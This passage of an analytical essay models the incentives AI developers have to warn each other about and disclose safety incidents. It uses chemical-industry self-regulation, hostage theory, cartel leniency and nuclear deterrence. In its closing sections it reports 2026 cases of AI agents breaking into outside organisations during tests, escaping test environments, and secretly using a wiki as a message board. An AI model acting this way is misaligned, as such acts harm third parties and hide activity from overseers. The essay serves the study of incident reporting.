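An accident at one chemical company could also harm its rivals, but the industry had much weaker enforcement. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Industry polls found that Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to figures King and Lenox cite in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

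Barnett and King measured how much one chemical company's accident cost the others. They studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they compared the share prices of other firms with chemical operations (735 in all) over the next five days with the prices they would have expected without the accident. A share price reflects both the harm investors expect a firm to suffer and any customers they expect it to gain, so how far a firm's price fell below the expected price is an estimate of L − g as a share of the firm's value.

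Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share price. Between Bhopal and the end of 1989, the loss was about 1.1%. For a company worth $100 billion, that increase would raise the value of a warning with Δp = 0.05 from $15 million to $55 million. One crisis can therefore give companies much more reason to prevent the next accident, even a small one.

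Earlier studies that Barnett and King cite also found that rivals tend to lose. When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 competitors fell by 1% on average. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall, although one might expect it to gain customers.

The chemical industry responded to Bhopal with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that began in Canada in 1985. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but members set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check their reports. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association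 had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

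Firms with worse emissions than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. From 1990 to 1996, members also improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 a year, or about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, but that test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They therefore warn against concluding that Responsible Care made its members worse, but are more confident that it didn't make them improve faster.

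Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with only about 2 for members. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully or had fewer cheap improvements left to make. King and Lenox measured pollution, and a company can prevent accidents without polluting less, so their result doesn't show whether members became safer.

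Not everyone reads the programme's history this way. The Oil Spill Commission cited an analysis that credited Responsible Care with some success because executives from leading firms put pressure on laggards at industry meetings. King and Lenox's figures suggest that this pressure was too weak, at least in the first years. The industry later added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to its reply to the research in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King himself concluded that effective programmes depend on outside groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and often have third parties check compliance, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

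Insurance also worked differently in the chemical and nuclear industries. After Bhopal, Barnett and King report, underwriters grew wary of anything associated with chemicals, including operations that posed no danger to the public. This added to the damage that all chemical firms shared, but did not reward any firm for being safer than the rest. The nuclear insurer, in contrast, charged safer firms lower premiums.

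Responsible Care seems to have reduced the harm that accidents did to other firms. Barnett and King found that the average loss to rivals became negligible after 1989, mainly because accidents at member companies did less damage to the rest of the industry. This held when they allowed for differences between years. They think this was probably because members opened their plants to visitors, explained the risks in advance and communicated quickly after an accident.

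A fall in L gives developers less reason to warn each other about incidents. If reassurance cut L from 60 to 30 in the running example, with g still at 10, A's warning would be worth only 1 and A would withhold it. An industry body that calms the public without making its members safer could therefore leave them with less reason to help each other.

### Whether AI developers share a fate

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best test so far of whether one developer's accident harms its rivals. Some of the political damage reached other developers, particularly those that make open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, many companies signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban such models, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. The signatories included Nvidia, Amazon,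 Microsoft and Meta. OpenAI and Google signed later, and Anthropic did not.

OpenAI's models are closed, so the open-weight developers were defending products that had played no part in the attack. Perrigo explains that open models are widely thought to be three to six months behind the closed ones that carried it out, and that users can sometimes remove their safeguards. Still, the letter shows only that these companies feared a ban, and the break-in may not have been the only cause of that fear. Governments in both the US and China were already considering restrictions, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*.

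The same companies also stood to gain from the accident. Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Nvidia then launched an alliance with 36 other companies to build open security tools, and cited the attack as a reason defenders needed them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not members. For an open-weight developer, the accident raised both L and g, and it is hard to tell which rose more.

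No public figures seem to isolate the break-in's effect on rivals' customers, valuations or poll ratings. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reported that OpenAI was gaining on Anthropic by some measures, which would be surprising if customers were fleeing OpenAI. But Mint attributed the change to costs and to complaints about the safeguards on one of Anthropic's models, so the article is very weak evidence about the break-in's effect. Nobody could yet repeat Barnett and King's study for AI, because they needed dozens of accidents to find an effect of about 1%.

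How an accident affects rivals may depend on how people explain it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the break-in the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent and treated it as a problem for the whole field (Jacobs, 2026, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). He asked OpenAI to publish full records of what its models had done, which would have warned every developer. Some security researchers instead blamed a badly configured test environment. If the public accepts Delangue's explanation, every developer comes under suspicion and L is large. If it blames the test environment, customers have a reason to move to a company that seems more careful, and g is larger. A rival can encourage this second view by advertising its own precautions, which may be cheaper than helping OpenAI avoid another accident.

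AI developers probably share a political fate to some extent. The White House accord, for instance, sets the same milestones for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It is much less clear that they share a commercial fate. Mint reported that companies now use a variety of models, so customers may be able to switch quickly. That makes AI more like the example with g = 30 than like nuclear power, where g was small.

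### Leaving the warning to someone else

Even a developer that would lose heavily from a rival's accident may hope that another company will prevent it. Suppose a third developer, C, has had the same near miss as A. Either could warn B, and a second warning would add nothing. With g = 10, A and C each gain 2.5 if B is warned, but the sender loses 2. If either expects the other to send the warning, it does best by keeping quiet and gaining the full 2.5.

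Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. In one equilibrium A always warns B and C never does, and in another the roles are reversed. If A and C can't settle who should warn B, there is a third equilibrium, in which each does so with probability 0.2. A then earns 0.5 by warning B and the same on average by staying silent (0.2 × 2.5). B has only a 36% chance of being warned, whereas A would certainly have warned B if only A had known. With five developers in A's position, the chance falls to about 24%.

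The chemical industry had a similar problem. Barnett and King found that members of Responsible Care got no more protection from other firms' accidents than non-members did, so a company could benefit without joining. Nash makes the same point about trade associations generally, since their lobbying can help firms that never join. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, attributes the problem to the harm that failed self-regulation often does to the whole industry.

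If an accident at B would also harm A, then A wants B to be careful with its own systems, but B has no selfish reason to take more care for A's sake. If B's gain of 6 from a warning comes entirely from a five-percentage-point fall in the risk of an accident, B would lose 120 in that accident. B will spend money on safety to avoid its own loss, but it has no selfish reason to count the 50 that A would lose as well.

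Large companies may end up sending most of the warnings. King and Lenox found that firms that were bigger, better known or more focused on chemicals were more likely to join Responsible Care, presumably because they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. Suppose B is a smaller developer that would lose only 30 from an accident at A and gain 10 from new customers. Warning A is then worth 1 to B but costs 2, so B sends nothing, while A goes on warning B.

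A could threaten to stop sending reports, but shared fate makes this threat harder to believe. Without spillover, A gains 2 a quarter by cutting off a partner that sends nothing back. With g = 10, cutting B off leaves A 0.5 a quarter worse off, because it makes an accident at B more likely. A might still do it for a while to get B to resume reporting, but B has reason to expect that A will give in first.

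Developers could avoid some of this harm by agreeing in advance that whoever finds a flaw first must warn the others. But a developer would then have to know whether a rival had already found the flaw, and the rival may not have told anyone.

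## Damaging secrets held as security for a promise

An agreement between A and B to warn each other is worth little if either can safely ignore it. The files they build up on each other might serve as security for it, like a watch that a pawnbroker holds until the borrower repays. Unlike an accident at B, which harms A whatever B wants, B's file harms A only if B chooses to publish it, so its value as security depends largely on when B would do that.

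### Where the idea of a hostage comes from

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) suggested that people who can neither trust each other nor go to court might learn from criminals and ancient despots. Ancient rulers, for example, exchanged hostages and drank wine from the same glass to show that it was not poisoned.

One of Schelling's cases is a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but expects the prisoner to go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise to keep quiet, but the kidnapper has no reason to believe him. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could confess to something that exposes him to blackmail or, if he has nothing to confess, commit a crime in front of the kidnapper. Either would make his promise believable. Schelling compares this to a company's legal "right" to be sued, which sounds like a burden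 but helps the company borrow money because lenders can hold it to its promise to repay.

The kidnapper and the prisoner can each ruin the other. The arrangement is more dangerous when only one side has that power. Schelling mentions a short story in which a man overhears a murder, and the killer forces him at gunpoint to leave his fingerprints and other false evidence, so that the police will charge him if they find the body. Schelling remarks that the eavesdropper should have insisted on evidence that implicated them both.

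Williamson (1983) applied the idea of hostages to business in *Credible Commitments*. He distinguished credible commitments, which are reciprocal acts that protect a relationship, from credible threats, which one side makes alone to gain an advantage over a rival. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, Williamson (1985) argued more generally that companies govern their contracts mainly through private arrangements and only secondarily through the courts. A covert pact between AI developers would have to rely on private arrangements alone.

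A hostage is good security for a promise if it is valuable to the giver, so that losing it hurts, and of little use to the holder, who might otherwise keep it even if the giver behaves well. The holder also has to return or destroy it as agreed, or the giver stays exposed after keeping the promise.

Even a valuable hostage may fail as security if the holder can't tell how much the giver cares about it. Schelling gives the example of a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court. The enemy may worry that the king secretly dislikes her. Schelling also imagined sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in Russia. He saw no chance that America would then launch a nuclear attack on Russia, but he doubted that the Russians could be quite sure of that.

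Company A's incident file is probably valuable enough to A to serve as security for a promise to company B. It meets the other requirements less well, because B could use A's failures to win A's customers, and B can't prove that it has deleted every copy.

### What a hostage adds to repeated dealing

Let H be the amount that A loses if B publishes its file, and suppose for now that B will certainly publish if it catches A withholding an incident. Withholding now puts H at risk as well as the future cooperation, so A shares if

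c ≤ δq[(b − c)/(1 − δ) + H]

Suppose q = 0.2 and δ = 0.65, a little below the 0.71 needed for repeated dealing alone to make A share. Future cooperation is then worth 4/0.35, or about 11.4, and δq is 0.13. Without a hostage, A saves 2 by withholding and loses about 1.5 on average, so it withholds. With a hostage of H = 4, the average loss rises to 0.13 × 15.4, or just over 2, so A shares.

A modest hostage can therefore make an arrangement work if it is already close to working. It helps much less with incidents that B is unlikely to hear about. H has to be about 19 if q falls to 0.1, and nearly 300 if q is 0.01, as it might be for a near miss.

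False alarms make this worse. If there is a 5% chance of one each quarter, as in the earlier example, and both companies publish when it happens, the H needed at q = 0.2 rises from about 4 to about 11. Companies that kept their promise also sometimes suffer the full loss.

The same files are much better at preventing leaks than at preventing withholding. If only a few people at B knew about A's incident, A might have an 80% chance of tracing a leak to B. With δ = 0.65 and H = 4, B would then lose about 8 on average by leaking. So a file barely large enough to stop B from withholding to save 2 could also stop it from leaking to gain 7.

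The two companies still have to build up these files, and at δ = 0.65 neither will send a full report until the other has a file. Schelling's general advice is to break a large bargain into small ones, so that nobody has to risk much at a time. Suppose that when a company reports a minor incident, the sender loses 1, the receiver gains 3, and the receiver's file grows by 2. The prospect of later cooperation is then enough to make both companies report minor incidents. After two quarters each file is worth 4, and the companies can move on to reporting serious incidents.

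They should not always demand the most damaging reports they can get, because the sender loses more by sending a more damaging report. With these numbers, if each extra unit of H adds more than about 0.09 to the loss from sending a report, demanding more damaging reports makes A less willing to share.

### Criminals, hawks and doves

Criminals have a similar problem, because they can't ask a court to enforce a deal. *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy* (Gambetta and Przepiorka, 2019) collects cases in which people solve it by giving each other incriminating facts. Gambetta found members of corrupt networks and online paedophile rings doing this. Some gangs and political organisations make recruits confess to a crime or commit one, which gives the organisation a hold over the recruits but gives them no hold over it. The head of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people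 who want affairs, recommended choosing a partner with as much to lose and called the result "mutually assured destruction".

These anecdotes show that people use the method, but not how often it works. Gambetta and Przepiorka think the method depends on outsiders who reliably punish a reported offence but rarely discover one themselves. If the police solve a crime on their own, the criminal's partner can no longer threaten to reveal it. When hackers eventually published the personal details of Ashley Madison's users, many of those secrets did their damage and could no longer serve as security.

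To test the idea, Gambetta and Przepiorka ran an experiment with 186 students at the University of Bologna. In each round, two anonymous players decided whether to enter a joint venture, like two criminals considering a robbery. If either stayed out, both received €4.50. If both went in, one of them, chosen at random, controlled the proceeds and could either share them, so that each earned €6.50, or take €8.50 and leave the other with a loss of €1. Someone who expected every player to take the money would average €3.75 by going in, less than the €4.50 from staying out.

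Players met a new random partner in every round, so they couldn't rely on repeated dealings with the same person. After eight rounds, the 94 students who had chosen to take the money at least three times received the label "hawk", and the other 92 received the label "dove". The hawk label was the compromising secret.

Some groups then played with a penalty and others without one. In the penalty groups, a player who knew their partner was a hawk could pay €0.50 after a venture to take €4 from the partner. When two known hawks met, each could also choose to punish only if the other did. For nine rounds the computer revealed every label, and for nine more the players decided whether to reveal their own.

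Without the penalty, hawks mostly tried to take the money from each other. With the penalty, they cooperated significantly more, even when the computer revealed their labels, though still less than doves did with other doves. When both hawks had chosen to reveal themselves, they cooperated about as much as doves. Simple group loyalty can't easily explain this, because hawks without a penalty also knew they had met another hawk.

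However, few hawks chose to reveal their labels. Gambetta and Przepiorka had predicted that more would do so when the penalty made it useful, but fewer did. The hawks who revealed themselves may also have been unusually inclined to cooperate, so I rely more on the smaller improvement under automatic disclosure.

The threat was also weak because, by the time a hawk had lost the money, punishing the partner would cost another €0.50 and recover nothing. A selfish player wouldn't do it, and a selfish partner would know this. In game theory, such a threat is not subgame perfect, meaning the player would do better not to carry it out when the time came. Gambetta and Przepiorka calculate that a selfish hawk should share only if more than half of the other hawks are vengeful enough to punish anyway.

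The same doubt applies to B's file. If A thinks there is only a 50% chance that B would publish after catching it, the file has to be worth 8 instead of 4. The students also had an advantage that developers lack. They saw on the computer what their partner had chosen after every venture, so q was 1.

### How leniency can make the threat believable

People who hold evidence of a joint offence often can't report it without incriminating themselves. Many countries reduce or cancel the penalty for an offender who comes forward and helps convict the others. This leniency can break up long-running conspiracies, but *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions* (Buccirossi and Spagnolo, 2005) uses a model to show that it can also unintentionally make a single illegal deal possible, by letting one party report the other without facing the full penalty.

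In the model, an entrepreneur bribes a bureaucrat, who is supposed to do an illegal favour afterwards. Suppose the favour is worth 100, the bribe is 40, and each of them, if convicted, would lose any gain and pay a fine of 50. They deliberately create evidence of the deal, such as a signed note, and each keeps a copy. Investigators have a 10% chance of finding it.

If the bureaucrat takes the money and does nothing, the entrepreneur can report him. But without leniency, she would then pay the full penalty of 50, compared with an average of 5 if she says nothing. The bureaucrat knows she won't report him, so he would keep the bribe and do nothing. She expects this, so she never pays it.

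Suppose the authorities cut the fine to 3 for anyone who reports. A cheated entrepreneur would rather pay 3 for certain than 5 on average, so her threat to report is believable. The bureaucrat does the favour, because otherwise he would lose the bribe and pay 50. Once he has done it, she has no reason to report him, because she would lose the 100. The evidence now works as a hostage for his promise, and it exists only because the two of them chose to create it.

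In general, the effect appears when the reduced fine is no higher than the average fine for staying silent, which is 5 here. A cut from 50 to 20 would leave the entrepreneur's threat empty. If the authorities instead offered one party a reward larger than anything it could expect to gain from the deal, that party would report even an honest partner, and the deal would collapse. Buccirossi and Spagnolo point out that few governments offer such rewards, partly because many people think it immoral to pay offenders.

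They also argue that moderate leniency can stabilise repeated deals. Cheating becomes less attractive if the victim will report it, because the cheat can no longer simply keep the money. More generous leniency has the opposite effect. These results come from a model, but Gambetta and Przepiorka cite a laboratory study by Bigoni and colleagues that gives the mechanism some support. In that study, members of experimental cartels used reports to the authorities to punish partners who had cheated.

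The messages between AI developers in a covert arrangement would be evidence like the signed note. They would show that the arrangement existed and expose both companies, regardless of which had the worse incidents. Whether the arrangement was unlawful would depend on its terms. If it was, and the authorities would punish both companies for taking part, B might not dare to reveal the messages. B's threat would be easier to believe if the authorities would forgive whichever company came forward, but that leniency could also tempt B to come forward before A does, even if A has kept every promise.

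### How incident secrets lose their force

Old incidents lose value as security. Once A has fixed the gap that let an agent escape, the story may even make A look diligent. Suppose that B's file on A is worth 8 today and loses 20% of its value each quarter. It will be worth 4.1 after three quarters and 3.3 after a year. By then, unless A has added to it, the file will be too small to make A report its next serious incident at q = 0.2 and δ = 0.65.

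Publication can remove most of a secret's value as a hostage at once. When California sued OpenAI over 80 incidents, any rival with private notes on the same events would have lost much of its hold over the company. The exchange can still continue, because more public exposure also raises q. At δ = 0.65, a rise in q from 0.2 to 0.3 is enough for A to share without a hostage.

Some secrets become more damaging with time. A might report a near miss to B, say it has fixed the fault, and then have a serious accident a year later from the same fault. The old report would then show that A had known about the fault. Neither company can predict this when A sends the report, which makes it hard to keep their files on each other roughly equal in how much damage they could do.

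The files may be unequal from the start. Suppose B's incidents are severe and A's are minor, so B would lose 20 if A published its file, and A would lose only 1 if B did. At q = 0.2 and δ = 0.65, B has good reason to report everything, but A still gains by withholding. A could also use its file to demand other things from B. Gambetta and Przepiorka note that such one-sided disclosure is very risky for the discloser, so it has to bring a high reward.

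A careful developer with few embarrassing failures has little to offer as security, like Schelling's prisoner with no crime to confess. It might be the partner B would most like, but its promise is harder to back with a damaging secret.

B also has trouble judging what a secret is worth. A could exaggerate a trivial incident or invent one that it can later disprove. It could hand over something that a journalist already has, or that it plans to announce the following week. B could ask for the original logs to check the story, but those would reveal more about how A's models work, and A might refuse for that reason alone.

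Publishing an old secret may also hurt B. Suppose B learned a year ago that A's agents could escape through a package server, and told nobody else. If an escaped agent has since harmed a hospital, people will ask why B kept quiet. The longer B waits, the worse its silence looks, while the secret usually becomes less embarrassing for A. A may then reasonably conclude that B will never publish.

A can't take back a report it has sent. Gambetta and Przepiorka list hidden copies among the main weaknesses of compromising information, along with the risk that the police will arrest one partner and offer leniency for evidence against the rest. For A, the equivalent of such an arrest would be a lawsuit in which B hands over A's reports to get a better settlement. Even if the two companies end their arrangement on good terms, B still has the file, and its next chief executive may not feel bound by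 the old understanding.

### Exposure without a threat

Nobody has to plan this, since a detailed report exposes A even if both companies are thinking only about safety. The closest match in the Bologna experiment is the stage where the computer revealed every label. The students hadn't chosen to make themselves vulnerable, but the hawks still cooperated somewhat more once a partner could punish them.

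It would be quite different for B to tell A that it will publish the file if A misses a report. In Williamson's distinction, two companies that knowingly accept similar exposure are making a mutual commitment, whereas a company that uses its file to coerce the other is making a threat. The threat might be unlawful even if the exchange of reports isn't. It would probably also make A more confident that B would publish, so the hostage would better deter A from staying silent.

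But it would also change what A writes down. In Hubert and Little's formal model of a bureaucracy, kompromat (compromising material used as leverage) can stop all communication from a subordinate who would otherwise have told the truth. The result may not carry over from a hierarchy to rivals, but A would have similar reasons for caution. Its lawyers would want to check every report, and its engineers would learn to leave out whatever sounded worst.

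A is more likely to become vague than to stop reporting. In the earlier example, a vague report left A 1.5 better off than a full one, and B had only a 3% chance of recognising it as dishonest. At δ = 0.65, H would have to be about 65 to prevent vague reports, compared with 4 to prevent silence. A vague report also adds less to B's file, so A has even more reason to send one if it thinks B is collecting material to use against it.

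## Deterrence and the advantage of disclosing first

B might publish its file on A because A broke a promise. But either company might also go public when neither has broken a promise, because it expects the story to come out and would rather tell it first. Nuclear strategists studied a similar problem in the 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had to consider whether it was safe to wait rather than strike first.

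### Surprise attack

Wohlstetter argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that owning nuclear weapons does not automatically deter an attack, because a surprise attack might destroy them on the ground. To deter an attack, a country needs second-strike capacity, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive for it to retaliate. Otherwise its enemy has a large first-strike advantage, meaning that the enemy does much better by attacking first than by letting the other side attack first.

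Cutting arsenals can make a surprise attack more tempting, which reverses the usual case for disarmament. Schelling considered a treaty that limits both sides' missiles and asked how many would survive such an attack. Suppose an attack destroys 90% of a country's missiles and the country needs 20 to retaliate. If it starts with 300 missiles, it has 30 left, but if it starts with 100, it has only 10, too few to retaliate.

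In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational people could frighten each other into a fight that neither wants. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling wanted to know whether such fears could compound through a "multiplier" effect and increase a small initial chance of an attack.

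Two countries may still fight even if both have secure nuclear weapons. If neither would risk nuclear war over a border skirmish, both may feel freer to start a skirmish. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. India and Pakistan fought a small war at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and scholars still disagree about whether the weapons encouraged the fighting or kept it small.

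Two developers with large files on each other could run into the same paradox. If publishing would start an exchange that leaves each of them 40 worse off, B is very unlikely to publish just because A's last report was two weeks late, and A knows this. The files may therefore deter outright betrayal but not late or vague reports. For those, B needs a smaller penalty, such as withholding its own reports for a quarter.

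### How a secret differs from a missile

If B publishes its file on A, A still has its file on B and can publish it in return. Both companies therefore have something like second-strike capacity from the start, as long as they keep copies. The closest thing to a disarming first strike is for A to publish its own incidents, which leaves B's file on A with very little value while A's file on B remains as damaging as before.

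A secret also stops working as a threat once it is published. A country that fires one missile can threaten to fire another, but after B has published everything it knows, A has nothing more to fear from B and no reason to keep cooperating. B could release one incident at a time, but journalists would immediately start looking for the rest.

B would face awkward questions if it published A's secrets, which weakens its threat to publish them but also makes it less likely to do so unprovoked. A probably has less to fear from B acting out of malice than from B confessing to something that involves them both.

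The largest difference from nuclear deterrence is that outsiders can reveal the secret, whereas they cannot launch a state's missiles. A journalist, victim, researcher or employee can make an AI developer's incident public, so A has some reason to disclose first even if it trusts B completely.

### When it pays to disclose

Let F be what a developer loses by disclosing an incident itself, and S what it loses if somebody else exposes the incident. If nobody ever finds out, it loses nothing. With a chance r of exposure, silence costs rS on average, so the developer does better by disclosing when

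r > F/S

Suppose a developer loses F = 10 if it discloses first and S = 40 if it stays silent and is exposed. Silence is the better choice only while the chance of exposure is below F/S, which is 25%. At a 20% chance, the average loss from silence is 8, so the developer keeps quiet. At 30% the average loss rises to 12, more than the 10 it would lose by disclosing, so it discloses. The first-disclosure advantage, S − F, is 30.

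If customers and regulators reward candour and F falls to 4, the limit drops to 10%. Raising S from 40 to 100 while F stays at 10 also lowers the limit to 10%, but a developer that faces a harsher penalty for concealment can respond by hiding incidents better, which lowers r.

The decision to disclose depends on the chance of exposure over the whole life of the secret. In the earlier examples, this was equivalent to about 34% for an escape and 4.8% for a near miss that only four engineers saw. The developer should therefore disclose the escape at once, but it keeps the near miss quiet even when F is only 4.

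A private warning to a rival raises r, the chance of exposure. Suppose A puts r at 20%, and telling B would add a separate 10% chance that the story gets out through B. That raises r to 28% and the average loss from 8 to 11.2, while the loss from publishing is 10. A therefore does better to warn everyone if it has a strong enough reason to warn B, and otherwise to tell nobody. Private incident-sharing is most attractive when the chance of exposure is very low or hardly affected by telling one more company.

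### Fear of the other's fear

Suppose agents from both A and B escaped through the same badly configured test environment, which an outside contractor runs. Each developer has told the other about its escape. If A goes public, reporters will ask who else used the contractor, and B will lose 40 unless it discloses on the same day.

Both companies have F = 10, but neither knows this about the other. Each thinks there is a 10% chance that its partner has F = 4, a 30% chance that it has F = 8 and a 60% chance that it has F = 10. The corresponding limits are 10%, 20% and 25%.

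If the chance that an outsider reveals the story is 9%, all three kinds of developer can keep quiet, provided each expects the other to do so. Now suppose a reporter calls the contractor and the chance rises to 12%. Then:

- A developer with F = 4 discloses, because 12% is above its limit.
- Any developer must now allow for a 10% chance that its partner is of this kind. The total chance of exposure is 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.10, or about 21%, so a developer with F = 8 discloses too.
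- The chance that the partner discloses is now 40%, which brings the total to about 47%. A developer with F = 10 also discloses.

A and B each lose 10, although they would have lost only 4.8 on average by staying silent. Neither was nervous about the outsider, but each feared that the other might be, or might think that its partner was. The public may well be better off, since it learns about the contractor's mistake.

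The developers could prevent this chain by promising to warn each other a few days before going public. If B plans to disclose, A then has time to disclose too and loses 10 instead of 40. With a 10% chance that B discloses, A's expected loss from waiting is 0.12 × 40 + 0.88 × 0.10 × 10, or about 5.7. This is less than the 10 it would lose by disclosing now, so A stays quiet. B also loses nothing by giving notice, unless it wants to win A's customers.

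### What cartel leniency programmes show

Competition authorities deliberately create this kind of race. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has given automatic immunity from prosecution to the first qualifying company that reports a cartel before an investigation begins. The programme lowers F for whoever reports first and leaves S high for everyone else. A notice period wouldn't help cartel members much, because the second company to confess doesn't get the same immunity.

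Leniency applications went from about one a year before 1993 to more than one a month afterwards. This shows that companies responded to the offer, but some of them may have been reporting cartels that were already collapsing. It is harder to tell whether fewer cartels form, since nobody can count the ones that stay hidden. The economist Nathan Miller tried to infer this from two decades of American prosecutions. If leniency both exposes and deters cartels, discoveries should jump when it begins and later fall below their old level. He found this pattern and estimated that leniency raised the detection rate by 62% and lowered the formation rate by 59%, though the second figure depends heavily on his model.

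Laboratory evidence is less encouraging. Bigoni and colleagues found that leniency prevented many experimental cartels, but that unreported ones charged higher prices. This fits Buccirossi and Spagnolo's argument that the threat of a report can also hold a conspiracy together.

AI developers can be much less sure of what will happen if they disclose first. The Justice Department can commit in advance to how it will treat a company that confesses to price-fixing, but nobody can guarantee how senators, customers and journalists will react to an escaped agent. A company that confesses to price-fixing also gives evidence against the other companies involved, whereas most AI incidents involve only one developer. The comparison with price-fixing works best when two developers share a secret, such as a covert arrangement or a fault at a common contractor.

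OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026 with six reports of unexpected model behaviour, may lower F in a different way, because any one report looks less alarming if developers disclose such events routinely. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, the company intends to publicly disclose some incidents before it has finished investigating them, and hopes that others will adopt similar standards. But the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI's own senior safety staff decide which incidents to investigate further.

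### The disclosures of 2026

The incidents that became public between July and September 2026 involved several developers, and many involved the same contractor. They are a rough test of whether one disclosure leads to another.

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) revealed that an autonomous agent had broken into part of the company's systems. Hugging Face didn't know whose model had carried out the attack, but it had already hired forensic specialists and contacted law enforcement. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its own models had done it during an internal test.

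OpenAI probably couldn't have kept quiet for long. Drawing on a conference talk by the company, Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them. By then Hugging Face had a strong clue to the attacker's identity, so r was presumably close to 1.

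Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, starting in April. The tests took place in environments run by Irregular, an outside testing company, and both companies had wrongly believed that the models had no internet access. Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, found all three cases by 24 July, notified Irregular and the victims on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. The two victims it reached hadn't noticed the break-ins.

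Meta's case came out through the press. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cited unnamed sources who said a Meta model had broken into another company and changed its internal systems during a test with Irregular. Meta confirmed a breach on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), but NPR (2026) reported that Meta wouldn't say more about what the model did.

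Google also disclosed its model's breaches only after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. In May, its Gemini model had broken into three companies during one of Irregular's evaluations. Irregular told Google at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google made sure that the three companies knew, but did not tell the public until 18 September. It said disclosure had not been necessary because the model had done no damage.

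OpenAI had two more incidents in this period. In one, its agents had used a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board for about two months, making more than 15,000 edits. Nolan (2026) reported this in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, drawing on the work of outside researchers. OpenAI confirmed it in September, only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet; OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

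The last case was in Australia, where an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurer, on 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the timeline from emails the government later gave to parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. It told the agency responsible on 10 September, through an inbox for public tip-offs, and the agency read the message the next day. The prime minister announced the breach on 24 September.

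| Incident | When the developer knew | When the public learned of the developer's role | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | 24 July | 30 July | 6 days |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | By 12 August | 24 September | At least 6 weeks |
| Google: three companies | End of July | 18 September | About 7 weeks |

The table leaves out Hugging Face, the German wiki and the Meta case, because it isn't clear when the developers first knew.

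### Whether one disclosure led to the next

Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted its search, but it is less clear that the disclosure also caused Anthropic to publish. By 27 July, Irregular and the victims Anthropic had reached all knew about the break-ins, which could easily have put r above 25%. But a company that simply believed in openness would also have published, and Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing.

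Rivals may have made disclosure less damaging instead of making silence more dangerous. Anthropic's account lists several ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's. For example, Anthropic's models had used an open internet connection, while OpenAI's had exploited an unknown software flaw to get out. Reuters drew the same contrast when Meta's case appeared. A developer with a milder incident can benefit from disclosing second, the reverse of cartel leniency. If a rival's disclosure lowers F from 10 to 7, the limit falls from 25% to 17.5%, even if the developer is no more likely to be exposed.

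The disclosures might also have come close together because several companies learned of similar incidents at about the same time, not because they were responding to each other. Irregular told all the affected developers about the problem in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Graber's *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (2026) makes a related point about the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Most of the agents on a shared message board joined the attack within a day, much like customers in a bank run. In Graber's model, though, they were responding separately to the same public discoveries, not to the number of agents that had already joined.

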